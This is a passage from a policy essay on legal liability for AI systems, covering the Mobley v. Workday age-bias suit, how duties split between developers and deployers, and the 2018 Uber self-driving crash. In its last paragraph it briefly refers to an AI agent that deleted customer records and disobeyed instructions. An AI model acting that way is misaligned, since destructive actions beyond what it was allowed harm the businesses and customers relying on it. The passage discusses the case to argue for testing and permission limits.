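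In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action that may include millions of applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as low. According to HR Dive, Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over a practice that merely has a worse effect on older people. The judge disagreed. In June 2026 she also kept the claims under California law, and on 6 July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal the age-law ruling before the case ends. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

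The case supports technology-neutral rules, because the judge could ask what Workday did for employers without first deciding whether its product was AI. A law that covers the supplier is also useful when one product screens applicants for many employers. But more than three years after Mobley sued, he has no decision on his main claim. The argument about agents also may not apply to the developer of a general chatbot, since a recruiter who pastes in 200 applications has not hired that developer to screen anyone.

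### When each side leaves it to the other

The main objection to putting duties on both makers and users is that the duties will overlap or leave gaps. Overlap mostly wastes money. A developer, a software firm and a bank might each run the same bias test on the same model, and bank examiners might then ask for a fourth. Lawmakers can reduce this duplication by letting the bank rely on the developer's results for the model and test only what the bank has added or changed.

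Gaps are more dangerous, because everyone may believe that somebody else has checked. Suppose a developer and a deployer run independent checks, and each would catch 90% of dangerous errors if it worked carefully. Together they would miss 1%. If each relaxed because it trusted the other, and caught only 60%, they would miss 16%, which is more than the 10% that one careful company would miss alone.

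In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to work out what she was. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had equipped it with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled that system while its own software was driving and relied on a human operator to step in. Uber didn't supervise the operator well enough, and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

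A law can make such gaps less likely by assigning each task to a named party and not letting that party use the other's check as an excuse. In the case of the agent that deleted customer records, the developer would have to test how often the agent disobeys instructions and tell its customers the results, and the company using the agent would have to limit what it can delete. If both failed, a court could hold both liable and divide the cost. The two would still argue about which failure mattered more, and a small company might struggle to prove what a large developer knew. So the developer should have to keep its test results and a record of what it told customers, and the company should keep a log of the permissions it gave the agent.
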